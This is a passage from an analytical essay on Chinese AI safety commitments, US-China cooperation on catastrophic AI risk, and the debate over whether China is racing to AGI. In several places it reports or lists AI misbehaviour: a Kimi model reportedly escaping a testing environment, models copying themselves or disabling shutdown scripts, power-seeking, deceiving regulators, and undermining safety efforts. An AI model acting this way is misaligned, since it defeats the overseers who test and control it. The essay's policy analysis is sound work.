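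The main difference concerns catastrophic risk. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to define dangerous capabilities in advance and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments cover data and critical infrastructure protection more fully, and include a line on open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government trying to encourage the industry. The signatures, which rose from 17 to 22 by July 2025, show that companies accept the language and that the ministry wants them to, but not that any company has delayed a release or changed a model.

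Published test results are a better guide to behaviour, but they are scarce. The SemiAnalysis review mentioned earlier found them for only 3.6 per cent of Chinese models. The figure measures disclosure. The sample must also include many models too weak to be dangerous, so the rate for the strongest models could be quite different.

Low disclosure also doesn't prove that Chinese companies have a different idea of safety, since Western companies that use the Western vocabulary can perform badly too. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

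CAICT's testing shows a gap between the risks it names and the results it publishes. Its 2024 benchmark included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but Ding found that its update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, where models make things up. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the benchmark. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT's first results that year covered agents running on personal devices, and that the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also does not name the models it tests, so a company with poor results faces little public pressure.

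Concordia AI tests models from outside, so its results don't depend on what developers choose to reveal. Its early 2026 results showed progress on misuse but none on loss of control. This could mean that companies take misuse more seriously, which would fit what Graylin's contacts suggested about their attitude to loss of control, or that loss of control is technically harder to prevent. When Concordia described the second version of its monitoring platform in August, it announced in the headline that "multiple models cross key threshold". Such a result shows how the models behave, but is little evidence of what their developers intended.

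The clearest case of a Chinese company giving up some capability to limit misuse is Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. That is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, but the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent.

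The change also targeted human attackers. The Straits Times reported that in August the earlier Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British AI Security Institute testing environment. That incident is closer to a loss-of-control problem. Less knowledge of hacking might make such escapes harder, but it would not reduce a model's tendency to attempt them.

### Whether cooperation needs a shared concept

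Two governments can work to prevent the same event without agreeing on why it matters or what to call it. Sheehan argues that a state may want even its rival to have certain safety tools, citing the technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations that the United States shared with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He notes that no equivalent exists yet for AI, and that both sides would first have to recognize a common threat. Recognizing a common threat requires less agreement than sharing a theory of AI safety.

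Speakers at a session of the 2026 Shanghai conference went further, arguing that countries need only compatible procedures, such as a common list of incident types, a standard form for reporting them and agreed thresholds for urgency. Graylin and colleagues compare this approach to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships without requiring either navy to change its view of the other.

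This approach works best for attacks by terrorists and criminals. Lu, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University devoted a whole report to such misuse of AI, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), after discussing it with Western institutes in Munich. In April 2026, scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, warned that within a year groups with limited skills could have some of the cyberattack methods that states have. They called on countries to work together against AI cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Both texts came out of meetings with Westerners, so they are better evidence of what Chinese experts will agree to than of what worries Chinese officials.

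When officials write for a Chinese audience, they can present AI risk as a threat from the United States rather than one the two countries share. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a government magazine in September that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh nonetheless took the article as a sign that both countries have reasons to want stronger governance. Both countries may well want protection from AI cyberattacks, but if each thinks the other is the most likely attacker, it will be reluctant to share what it knows about defending itself.

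Loss-of-control events are fairly easy to describe, even though this is where the two sides' theories differ most. Examples include a model copying itself to another computer, disabling its shutdown script or breaking out of a test environment. TC260 already describes several such events in terms an American laboratory could use, and neither side would have to accept the other's views on superintelligence to report them.

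The new US–China channel for reporting AI incidents, agreed at the September summit, could use a list like this. Without one, officials might disagree about whether a chatbot that spreads banned political content counts as an incident. However, a list would not ensure that either side answers when the other calls. During the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, both sides agreed that the object was a balloon, but Thorbecke recalls that Beijing still declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line.

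Shared procedures help much less with a slowdown, which requires governments to give something up before anything has gone wrong. Their willingness to do so depends on how likely they think a disaster is, and how soon. Concordia AI found that a Chinese think tank's report gave loss of control a medium-to-low ranking. A government that agrees with that ranking has little reason to make the sacrifice now, even if it defines the risk exactly as Amodei does. Beijing also suspects the motives behind the idea. When Amodei proposed in September to pace frontier development worldwide, he also said that democracies should keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies.

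## The argument that China's proposals make cooperation on catastrophic risk possible

People who want to work with China on preventing AI disasters disagree about how far to go, but most of them draw on the same four premises:

- Some AI catastrophes would cross borders, wherever the AI came from.
- No safeguard works for long if a country with leading AI developers stays outside it.
- China's leaders have their own reasons to prevent such events.
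- China's proposals offer places to negotiate and people to negotiate with.

### Who relies on which premise

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment starts from the first premise. On 13 May 2026, the day before President Trump met Xi in Beijing, he wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that people could misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) used an example from two other academics to argue that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world much as the COVID pandemic did.

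MIRI relies most on the premise about countries that stay outside an agreement. Its report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The report therefore says a halt must extend to all countries. In a LessWrong post, MIRI adds that not every country has to sign, as long as the members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing and can use that control against holdouts. That might work against a small country, but it seems unlikely to work against China.

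The premise doesn't fully hold for more modest safeguards. If an American company trains its models to refuse requests for help with bioweapons, an attacker has one fewer source of help, whatever China does. But the attacker may be able to download a less guarded model. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, refused such requests less reliably than American models did.

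The Future of Life Institute puts more weight on China's self-interest. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), by the institute's policy director, responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which urged the United States to beat China to AGI. Brakel argued that an American race to AGI endangers Americans too if nobody can control the technology, and that if somebody can, a rival about to lose may attack first. He expected China to see these dangers and thought the more safety-minded voices in Beijing were winning "for now", though he named two influential opponents of restraint, including the science minister, Yin Hejun.

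The advocates rely least on the premise about China's proposals. MIRI quotes the 2023 Initiative's support for an international institution, but Singer's article doesn't mention the Initiative, the Action Plan or WAICO. In 2024, Brakel hoped to keep China in the discussions through two meetings hosted by Western governments in San Francisco and Paris. Someone could accept the other three premises and conclude that Washington and Beijing only need to talk directly. China's diplomacy has probably helped more by bringing people together than through its proposals, because the annual Shanghai conference gives foreign researchers a reason to visit and officials a reason to meet them.

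### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS has produced the most detailed proposals that prominent Chinese and Western experts have signed together. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023, the month Xi announced his Initiative. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The 19 signatories asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy. The signatories also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

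The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, defined the red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
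- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The participants also proposed denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit found that their AI rules met a common standard.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The full list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also includes the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. IDAIS says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doesn't name them or report any promises they made.

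The scientists asked for new institutions when they met in Venice in September 2024. Gardels printed their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum measures, such as registering models. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a detailed argument that their system was unlikely to cause harm. For the most capable models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The scientists also wanted global funds for research on safety and verification, which would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development. The signatories included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of Carnegie; Sam Bowman of Anthropic; and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu.

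At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Earlier, they had described the danger as lying mostly in the future. They repeated the call for red lines and wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. This meeting also had closer links to the Chinese state, since the Shanghai AI Lab co-hosted it and two signatories worked at CAICT.

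The London statement of April 2026 is narrower, dealing mainly with terrorists and criminals, but it proposes firmer rules. The English text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement recommends that governments and developers agree, in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of hacking ability at which a model must undergo testing and a delayed release. It assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

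These statements show that senior scientists from both countries can agree on a precise and demanding text, and that people close to the Chinese government will sign it, though the statements don't commit any government. Gardels compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 and helped prepare the way for nuclear treaties. The first of those treaties came six years after the meetings began, but the London statement predicted that small groups would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

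It is also hard to tell whether the meetings changed Chinese policy. The warnings in TC260's 2024 framework resemble the Beijing red lines, but a Chinese standards committee had raised deception and self-replication a month before the Beijing meeting. The scientists may have strengthened an idea that was already circulating among Chinese officials.

The Chinese side of these exchanges also depends heavily on a few people. CnAISDA leaders Xue Lan and Yi Zeng have each signed several IDAIS statements. China-US Focus reported that they were also the only two Chinese experts on Senator Sanders's panel in April 2026. If they lost their standing in Beijing, Western researchers would lose some of their best contacts at once.

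### From talks to a treaty

In the most modest version of the argument, the two countries would hold talks only to learn from each other. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dialogue that "is not a negotiation at all". Each government would explain how it identifies, tests for and responds to a particular danger. They would update each other regularly and perhaps promise to call if something urgent came up. MacCarthy and Schonander also want a shared understanding before anyone negotiates over outcomes.

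Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren made a similar case on a visit to China from 22 to 28 April 2026. Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the US National Security Council staff. Beall runs the AI Policy Network and was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Elmgren is a China specialist at IAPS and used to work at OpenAI. They spoke at a forum in Shanghai and another in Beijing, and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives.

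All three talked about loss of control. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how developers might use several layers of monitoring and other AI systems to supervise systems too complex for people to oversee unaided. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs that people are losing control of an AI system.

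*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) concludes that there is a basis for "structured dialogue" and that "common cause on those risks is not a concession". It adds that if Americans stay away, the risk will be just as large and other people will design the rules. The writers' backgrounds make them harder to dismiss as naive about security, but their account provides little evidence about China because it doesn't quote any Chinese participant or say what anyone offered. Judging by this text, IAPS belongs at the modest end of the scale, although Kelly's warning signs could become the basis for something more practical.

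A more ambitious step than talks alone is to agree on narrow measures, such as incident hotlines and common ways of testing for biological and cyber misuse. Singer's article proposes something between the two. He thought 2026 was a better time for talks than 2024, when the Geneva talks failed because the two sides came to discuss different things. Since then, frontier models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to catch up soon. China was also investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled what his company had found.

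Singer wanted the governments to begin with how to test models, including how to organize "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. Under his proposal, they would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He rejected trading chips for safety promises, and called a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". The article gives Singer's own view, since Carnegie takes no institutional position, and its president had signed the more ambitious Venice statement.

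Several Chinese experts also prefer narrow measures. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. MIRI's memo quotes Xiao from a year earlier on the need for cooperation against existential risks. She may well still hold that view, but her 2026 proposals are much narrower than what MIRI wants.

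The most ambitious advocates want a treaty. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose one that would allow frontier development under strict supervision. Developers who used more than a set amount of computing power in training would face audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could order them to pause. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents such a treaty as the standard solution when each country would regulate if it knew the other would too.

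The Future of Life Institute is harder to classify because it wants limits on AGI in the long run but would start with much less. It published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and its president, Max Tegmark, opposed a proposed American "Manhattan Project" for AGI in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). Brakel also wrote of global cooperation on limits to AI development, but the next steps he suggested were meetings of technical experts on benchmarks, evaluations and company obligations, which Singer could have supported.

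MIRI's proposals go furthest. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that much to train its R1 model, so China would have to stop its companies from training the kind of models they have already released. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that anyone with more than 16 advanced Nvidia chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored site. As a last resort, members could attack facilities being used to try to build superintelligence. The United States and China would run the system together at first, and each would have a veto.

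MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept this all at once. It proposes that the two countries start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other about major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify. MIRI intends these steps to lead to a halt. Singer could support several of the early ones, but as safeguards for a competition that Singer expects to continue.

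The claim that cooperating on shared risks requires no concession is true of talks and most narrow measures, because neither government has to give up chips or slow its companies, but it isn't true of a halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. China would also have to give something up, including part of its diplomatic position. Its own proposals promise developing countries a larger voice, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, another of the experts in Concordia AI's collection, warned against leaving AI governance to a closed club of a few technological powers. MIRI's two-member council would be such a club, at least at first.

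### Whether China's statements are cheap talk

The premise that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to prevent a catastrophe rests largely on what they and their advisers have said. Sceptics can answer that insincere leaders would say the same things, because they give up nothing by saying them. For example, Xi can call for human control of AI without delaying any models.

A Chinese government statement expressing fear of losing control of AI may be weak evidence of real fear, because a government that only wanted prestige might say the same. If, hypothetically, a government that felt this fear would certainly say so, and one that only wanted prestige would say so 90 per cent of the time, an observer who initially thought the two equally likely should put the chance of real fear at only about 53 per cent after hearing the statement. Most of the thirteen entries in MIRI's memo add little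 to the first few, because a government seeking prestige would also repeat itself.

Nonbinding statements can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome, because neither gains by lying. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* gives a reason to think they do. It calls the race to AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, because nobody yet knows how to control the result. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser, so each side is tempted to promise restraint and carry on. A government that believed it was in a suicide race would gain nothing by cheating, so other governments could take its warnings more or less at face value.

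This argument only works if China's leaders believe that loss of control is a serious and near-term risk, and their statements were supposed to show whether they do. If they think loss of control is unlikely or far away, they are in an ordinary race and would benefit if the Americans became frightened and slowed down. China's dismissal of the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fits neither interpretation well. A government using safety talk to hold back its rival should have welcomed those calls. A government that believed it was in a suicide race should have welcomed them too, unless it objected to Amodei's wish to keep democracies ahead.

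The advocates have better evidence in a few actions that an indifferent government would not bother to take. The Shanghai AI Lab wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI that covers scheming, self-replication and AI that does its own research without control. Concordia AI reported in 2025 that the lab had then tested 18 leading models against the framework's warning signs. The tests required skilled people and computing power, and they are good evidence that researchers at a state-backed institution take these dangers seriously. Singer went further and concluded that recognition of extreme risks was "no longer one-sided". This may be true of the scientists, but one laboratory's tests are little evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

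Government support for CnAISDA is weaker evidence, because a country might back such a body mainly to get invited to meetings. An official of China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed this support in July 2025. The study of CnAISDA that Singer and Elmgren co-wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) said that getting invited to meetings was probably the main motive, and that China's motivation to address catastrophic risks "might be limited". Both were calling for talks a year later, which is consistent with the study because a conversation about testing doesn't require a strongly motivated partner.

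MacCarthy and Schonander point to China's binding rules on generative AI, in place since 2023. These rules burden companies, but they deal mainly with political content and data. The voluntary company commitments are more relevant to catastrophic risk but demand much less of companies. CAICT collected 43 examples of how signatories carry them out, and Concordia AI found the descriptions fairly generic. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a measurable drawback, but that was one company's decision, not the government's.

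The TC260 framework of September 2026 is only guidance, but its readers are Chinese developers and regulators who may have to act on it. A government probably wouldn't fill its own technical guidance with warnings about AI that deceives its testers just to impress foreigners. The framework is therefore stronger evidence of official concern than the speeches around it, and MIRI was right to add it to its memo in October.

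None of these advocates cites a case in which Beijing ordered a Chinese company to hold back a powerful model because of catastrophic risk, or let foreign inspectors test one before release. Either would be hard to dismiss as public relations. Talks can go ahead without such evidence, and so can measures against terrorists, whom China has obvious reasons to fear, but a halt would need much more. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments won't trust each other, so their proposal relies on verification. But inspections only help once a government has agreed to them, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

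## The claim that China was not racing, before and after DeepSeek

Before 2025, people who wanted Western AI companies to slow down often heard the objection that China would overtake those companies. Some answered that China was not in the race, so the United States could pause without first getting Beijing to agree. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1, two models that came close to the best American ones. Critics then said AI safety researchers had been badly wrong about China.

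Some of them had been wrong, but it depends on what they meant by "racing". The word has at least four meanings in this debate:

- **Catching up in capability.** Chinese models approach or pass the best American ones, for whatever reason.
- **Running a state AGI programme.** The government concentrates money, chips and researchers on building AGI, much as the United States did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.
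- **Seeking a decisive strategic advantage.** China's leaders want AI powerful enough to give them lasting dominance over their rivals.
- **Refusing to slow down.** China would carry on even if the United States stopped.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A private company can catch up while its government is mainly interested in factory robots, and a government with no AGI programme may still reject a pause because it wants economic growth.

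The American case for racing relies heavily on the idea that winning would bring a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the prediction that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both want democracies to reach AGI before authoritarian states.

People on both sides tended to switch between meanings without noticing. For example, DMMF, an Effective Altruism Forum user, asked why so many people accepted the claim "If we don't build AGI, then China will". DMMF doubted it partly because China was short of chips, which affects whether China could catch up, and partly because AGI might threaten the Communist Party, which affects whether China would want to.

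### What people said before January 2025

Several of the best-known claims appear in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post with an appendix of "Bad Predictions". In the boldest, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, said on a podcast in about 2023 that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries".

The list also quotes a forum user called Eva_B, who wrote in 2023 that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" to compete with the United States on AGI. The quotation omits that Eva_B was discussing AGI built mainly by scaling up large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Eva_B argued that American export controls would leave China ever further behind in chips, and that the Communist Party would not tolerate chatbots it couldn't reliably censor. Eva_B therefore expected Chinese language models either to stay weak or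 to get their developers into trouble with the government.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is on the list for a remark that one commenter took to mean that China would, for completely selfish reasons, prefer narrow AI, which the Party could control, to general AI. That could be true however good Chinese models became, because it is a claim about what would suit China's leaders. Yudkowsky also didn't assume that China would stop by itself. In a 2023 essay he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for any government, and wrote that if the United States went first it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage.

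The list also includes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI. In *Should we halt progress in AI?*, an interview with him from the months after GPT-4's release, the answer to whether a pause would give China time to catch up was "Probably not."

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the Commission's annual report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found that the report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it.

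Lovely also saw ordinary industrial ambition in China's 2017 national AI plan, which people often cite as proof of a race because it sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. He based this on the plan's target for the size of the industry, which was only slightly above what market forecasters expected for China anyway. He also pointed out technical mistakes in the Commission's report, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

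Lovely's criticism was narrower than his headline. He wrote that he was "not asserting that China is definitively NOT rushing to build AGI", only that the Commission had offered no evidence that it was. Two commissioners defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025) shortly after R1 came out. One of them, Michael Kuiken, argued that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States needed to be "the first mover". Kuiken's argument is a reason for an American programme whether or not Beijing has one, so it doesn't address Lovely's complaint about Helberg.

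The pseudonymous researcher gwern went further than Lovely in a comment on his article: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project. There is no race." Gwern was summarizing what the physicist Steve Hsu had reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to gwern's summary, the Chinese were content to let Americans chase AGI and then catch up "a few years later" as a "fast follower", and nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from the very top of the government.

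Hsu described "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, though he thought it might not fully catch up. He also mentioned national plans for data centres and domestic chips. Hsu was describing people who expected to stay close, but Gwern portrayed them as not trying.

Gwern's main question, which didn't depend on this, was what the United States would do with the time if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Gwern later put the challenge on a separate page, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, which includes the remark that it is easy to win a race "when only one side is racing". That remark now looks wrong, but a shorter American lead makes Gwern's question harder to answer.

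### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, roughly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. SemiAnalysis averaged their results on four benchmarks, setting the best result of the period at 100 on each, and V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. R1, released in January 2025, worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 models had done since September 2024. A later LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around the time of R1.

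DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure, which excluded earlier research and failed experiments, was far below the sums people associated with frontier AI. Lovely later made the fair objection that nobody outside the American companies knew how efficiently they trained their own models. He wrote that V3 and R1 may have increased the capability that a given amount of money could buy, but didn't surpass the best existing models.

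DeepSeek's low cost weakened a common argument, made by Gwern and others, that the absence of giant Chinese training runs was a sign that China wasn't a serious competitor. The company came close to the leading models without a billion-dollar run and apparently without instructions from China's leaders. According to ChinaTalk, all of its money came from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. V3 and R1 were strong evidence that China could catch up, but gave little reason to think that the state was running an AGI programme.

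The government did take notice afterwards. Within weeks, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. Allen Zhu, a prominent Chinese investor who had called believers in AGI "delusional", said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe". Anyone who argued after January 2025 that China wasn't racing had to explain why this attention didn't amount to an AGI programme.

### The argument on LessWrong

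*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post by a self-described game theorist, accused the site's users of underestimating both China's technical ability and the priority it gave to AI. Its larger complaint was that people who prided themselves on revising their beliefs had made confident predictions about China, and few had admitted they were wrong. The post also asked how many of them had supported a pause because they thought only Western companies mattered.

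This criticism of Leahy and Eva_B was fair. Leahy didn't limit the statement to a particular period or type of risk, and within two years Chinese companies were giving away models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Eva_B was wrong even about language models alone, since the gap between Chinese and American models shrank and the Chinese government celebrated DeepSeek instead of punishing it.

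Leahy replied that only American companies had been stoking the race when he made the remark. "They got what they asked for," he wrote, and other countries had since joined in. He also objected to people treating a line from an old podcast as a permanent forecast. People do think aloud on podcasts, but listeners deciding in 2023 whether to support a pause needed to know about the next few years, and his answer was wrong about those years. No one in the thread showed that American talk of a race had caused DeepSeek's success.

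Gwern was roughly right that China would catch up as a fast follower, but thought it would take years and that nobody was investing seriously. Lovely, who had published gwern's comment approvingly, conceded that the part about a lack of interest and investment didn't "hold up as well". Another commenter defended the whole list by saying that everyone had expected China to be a fast follower, but Leahy and Eva_B plainly hadn't.

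Lovely had the strongest defence, since he had criticized a lack of evidence rather than made a prediction. He now said that DeepSeek had probably made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. He still didn't think that "China" was racing towards it, and applied the same standard to the United States, where some companies were racing with varying levels of official support. When the post's author asked what would change his mind, Lovely suggested "some dramatic action like consolidating large amounts of compute" (computing power) in government-owned or government-contracted projects.

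He gave an example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, in which China builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and moves its best researchers there. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to one group of companies, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to the site. Lovely asked whether the author wanted to propose different thresholds.

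The author didn't propose any, and replied that a race needn't involve "a dramatic centralized investment". The author said China had caught up, and might even be winning because it released its models openly. This changed the question from whether the state was trying to build AGI to how good Chinese models were. Lovely's test was too strict, since a government could do a great deal to advance AGI without meeting it, but people could at least check later whether it had been met.

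Another commenter asked for evidence that Chinese companies or the Party wanted AGI, rather than useful AI that kept up with the West. The author again pointed to the quality of Chinese models. The commenter replied that someone can want excellent language models without believing that AGI is coming.

The author was also too quick to connect these failures to the case for a pause, arguing that Chinese companies were "not pausing" and evidently didn't find the arguments for a pause persuasive. American companies weren't pausing either, so China's behaviour in those years is little evidence of what it would do if American companies paused. One sympathetic reader accepted that people had been wrong about how far behind China was and had been surprised that it released its best models openly, but wrote that the idea that China would ignore a Western pause was "still your own theory".

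### The later case that China is not racing

In April 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The debate covered only what China was trying to do and deliberately left out how close it was to AGI.

Part of the debate is about translation. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or the more modest "general-purpose AI". The Believer argues everybody was talking about AGI at the time. The Skeptic points to a People's Daily article from a couple of months later, which explained the phrase as AI that can do many different tasks. When the industry ministry later funded work under this heading, it asked for data centres with just 1,024 advanced chips and listed the topic alongside the metaverse.

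China's AI spending is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced one trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The Believer sees this as a commitment to compete. The Skeptic puts it at $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, drones and new materials, while the American Stargate project alone intended to spend $100 billion a year on data centres. The Skeptic adds that China acquired more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters, many of them underused. A government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably have concentrated them.

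The Believer's case is strongest on the companies. Liang has said of DeepSeek, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as his company's ultimate goal. ChinaTalk still judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but said it would reconsider if the state or major investors began to centralize resources and changed their tone, a test close to Lovely's.

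Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the fullest version of the argument later in 2025 in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, written with Kristy Loke for The Wire China. They accept that Chinese models had matched Western ones but deny that China is aiming for AGI. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. According to the article, China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they even wanted it. The government responded to its companies' success by promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

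On this account, the race to AGI is among American companies, which use fear of China to ask for energy, copyrighted data and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh had put this more strongly in a paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one.

The companies' self-interest is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the claims false. The headline is also too broad, since Liang, Yang and Wu are in China and say that they want AGI. The two writers' claim about the state is well supported, but their claim that China has a "strong appetite for cooperation" is less convincing. A government may have no AGI programme and still dislike the limits that foreigners propose, as Beijing showed in September 2026 when it rejected the American calls for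 a slowdown.

In 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offered a more useful description than either "racing" or "not racing". Chinese developers, in this account, compete hard in three areas:

- **Efficiency:** getting more out of limited chips, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory.
- **Adoption:** giving models away so that developers around the world build on them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.
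- **Physical integration:** putting AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots.

State policy pushes in the same direction. The "AI Plus" programme supports the use of AI in fields such as manufacturing, education and health care, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry. Brookings also says that Chinese companies follow this strategy partly out of necessity. They have less money than their American rivals and can't buy as many advanced chips, so they have to economize. Their strategy is therefore weaker evidence of what they want, because a company that wanted to build AGI with enormous data centres would also have to economize if it couldn't get the chips.

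Beijing's decisions are more informative. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, China limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry. A government that expected AGI within a year or two would probably have taken every chip it could get. But a government preparing for a longer race might also have limited imports, so the decision is better evidence that Beijing did not expect AGI that soon than that it was not racing.

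### How close Chinese models are now

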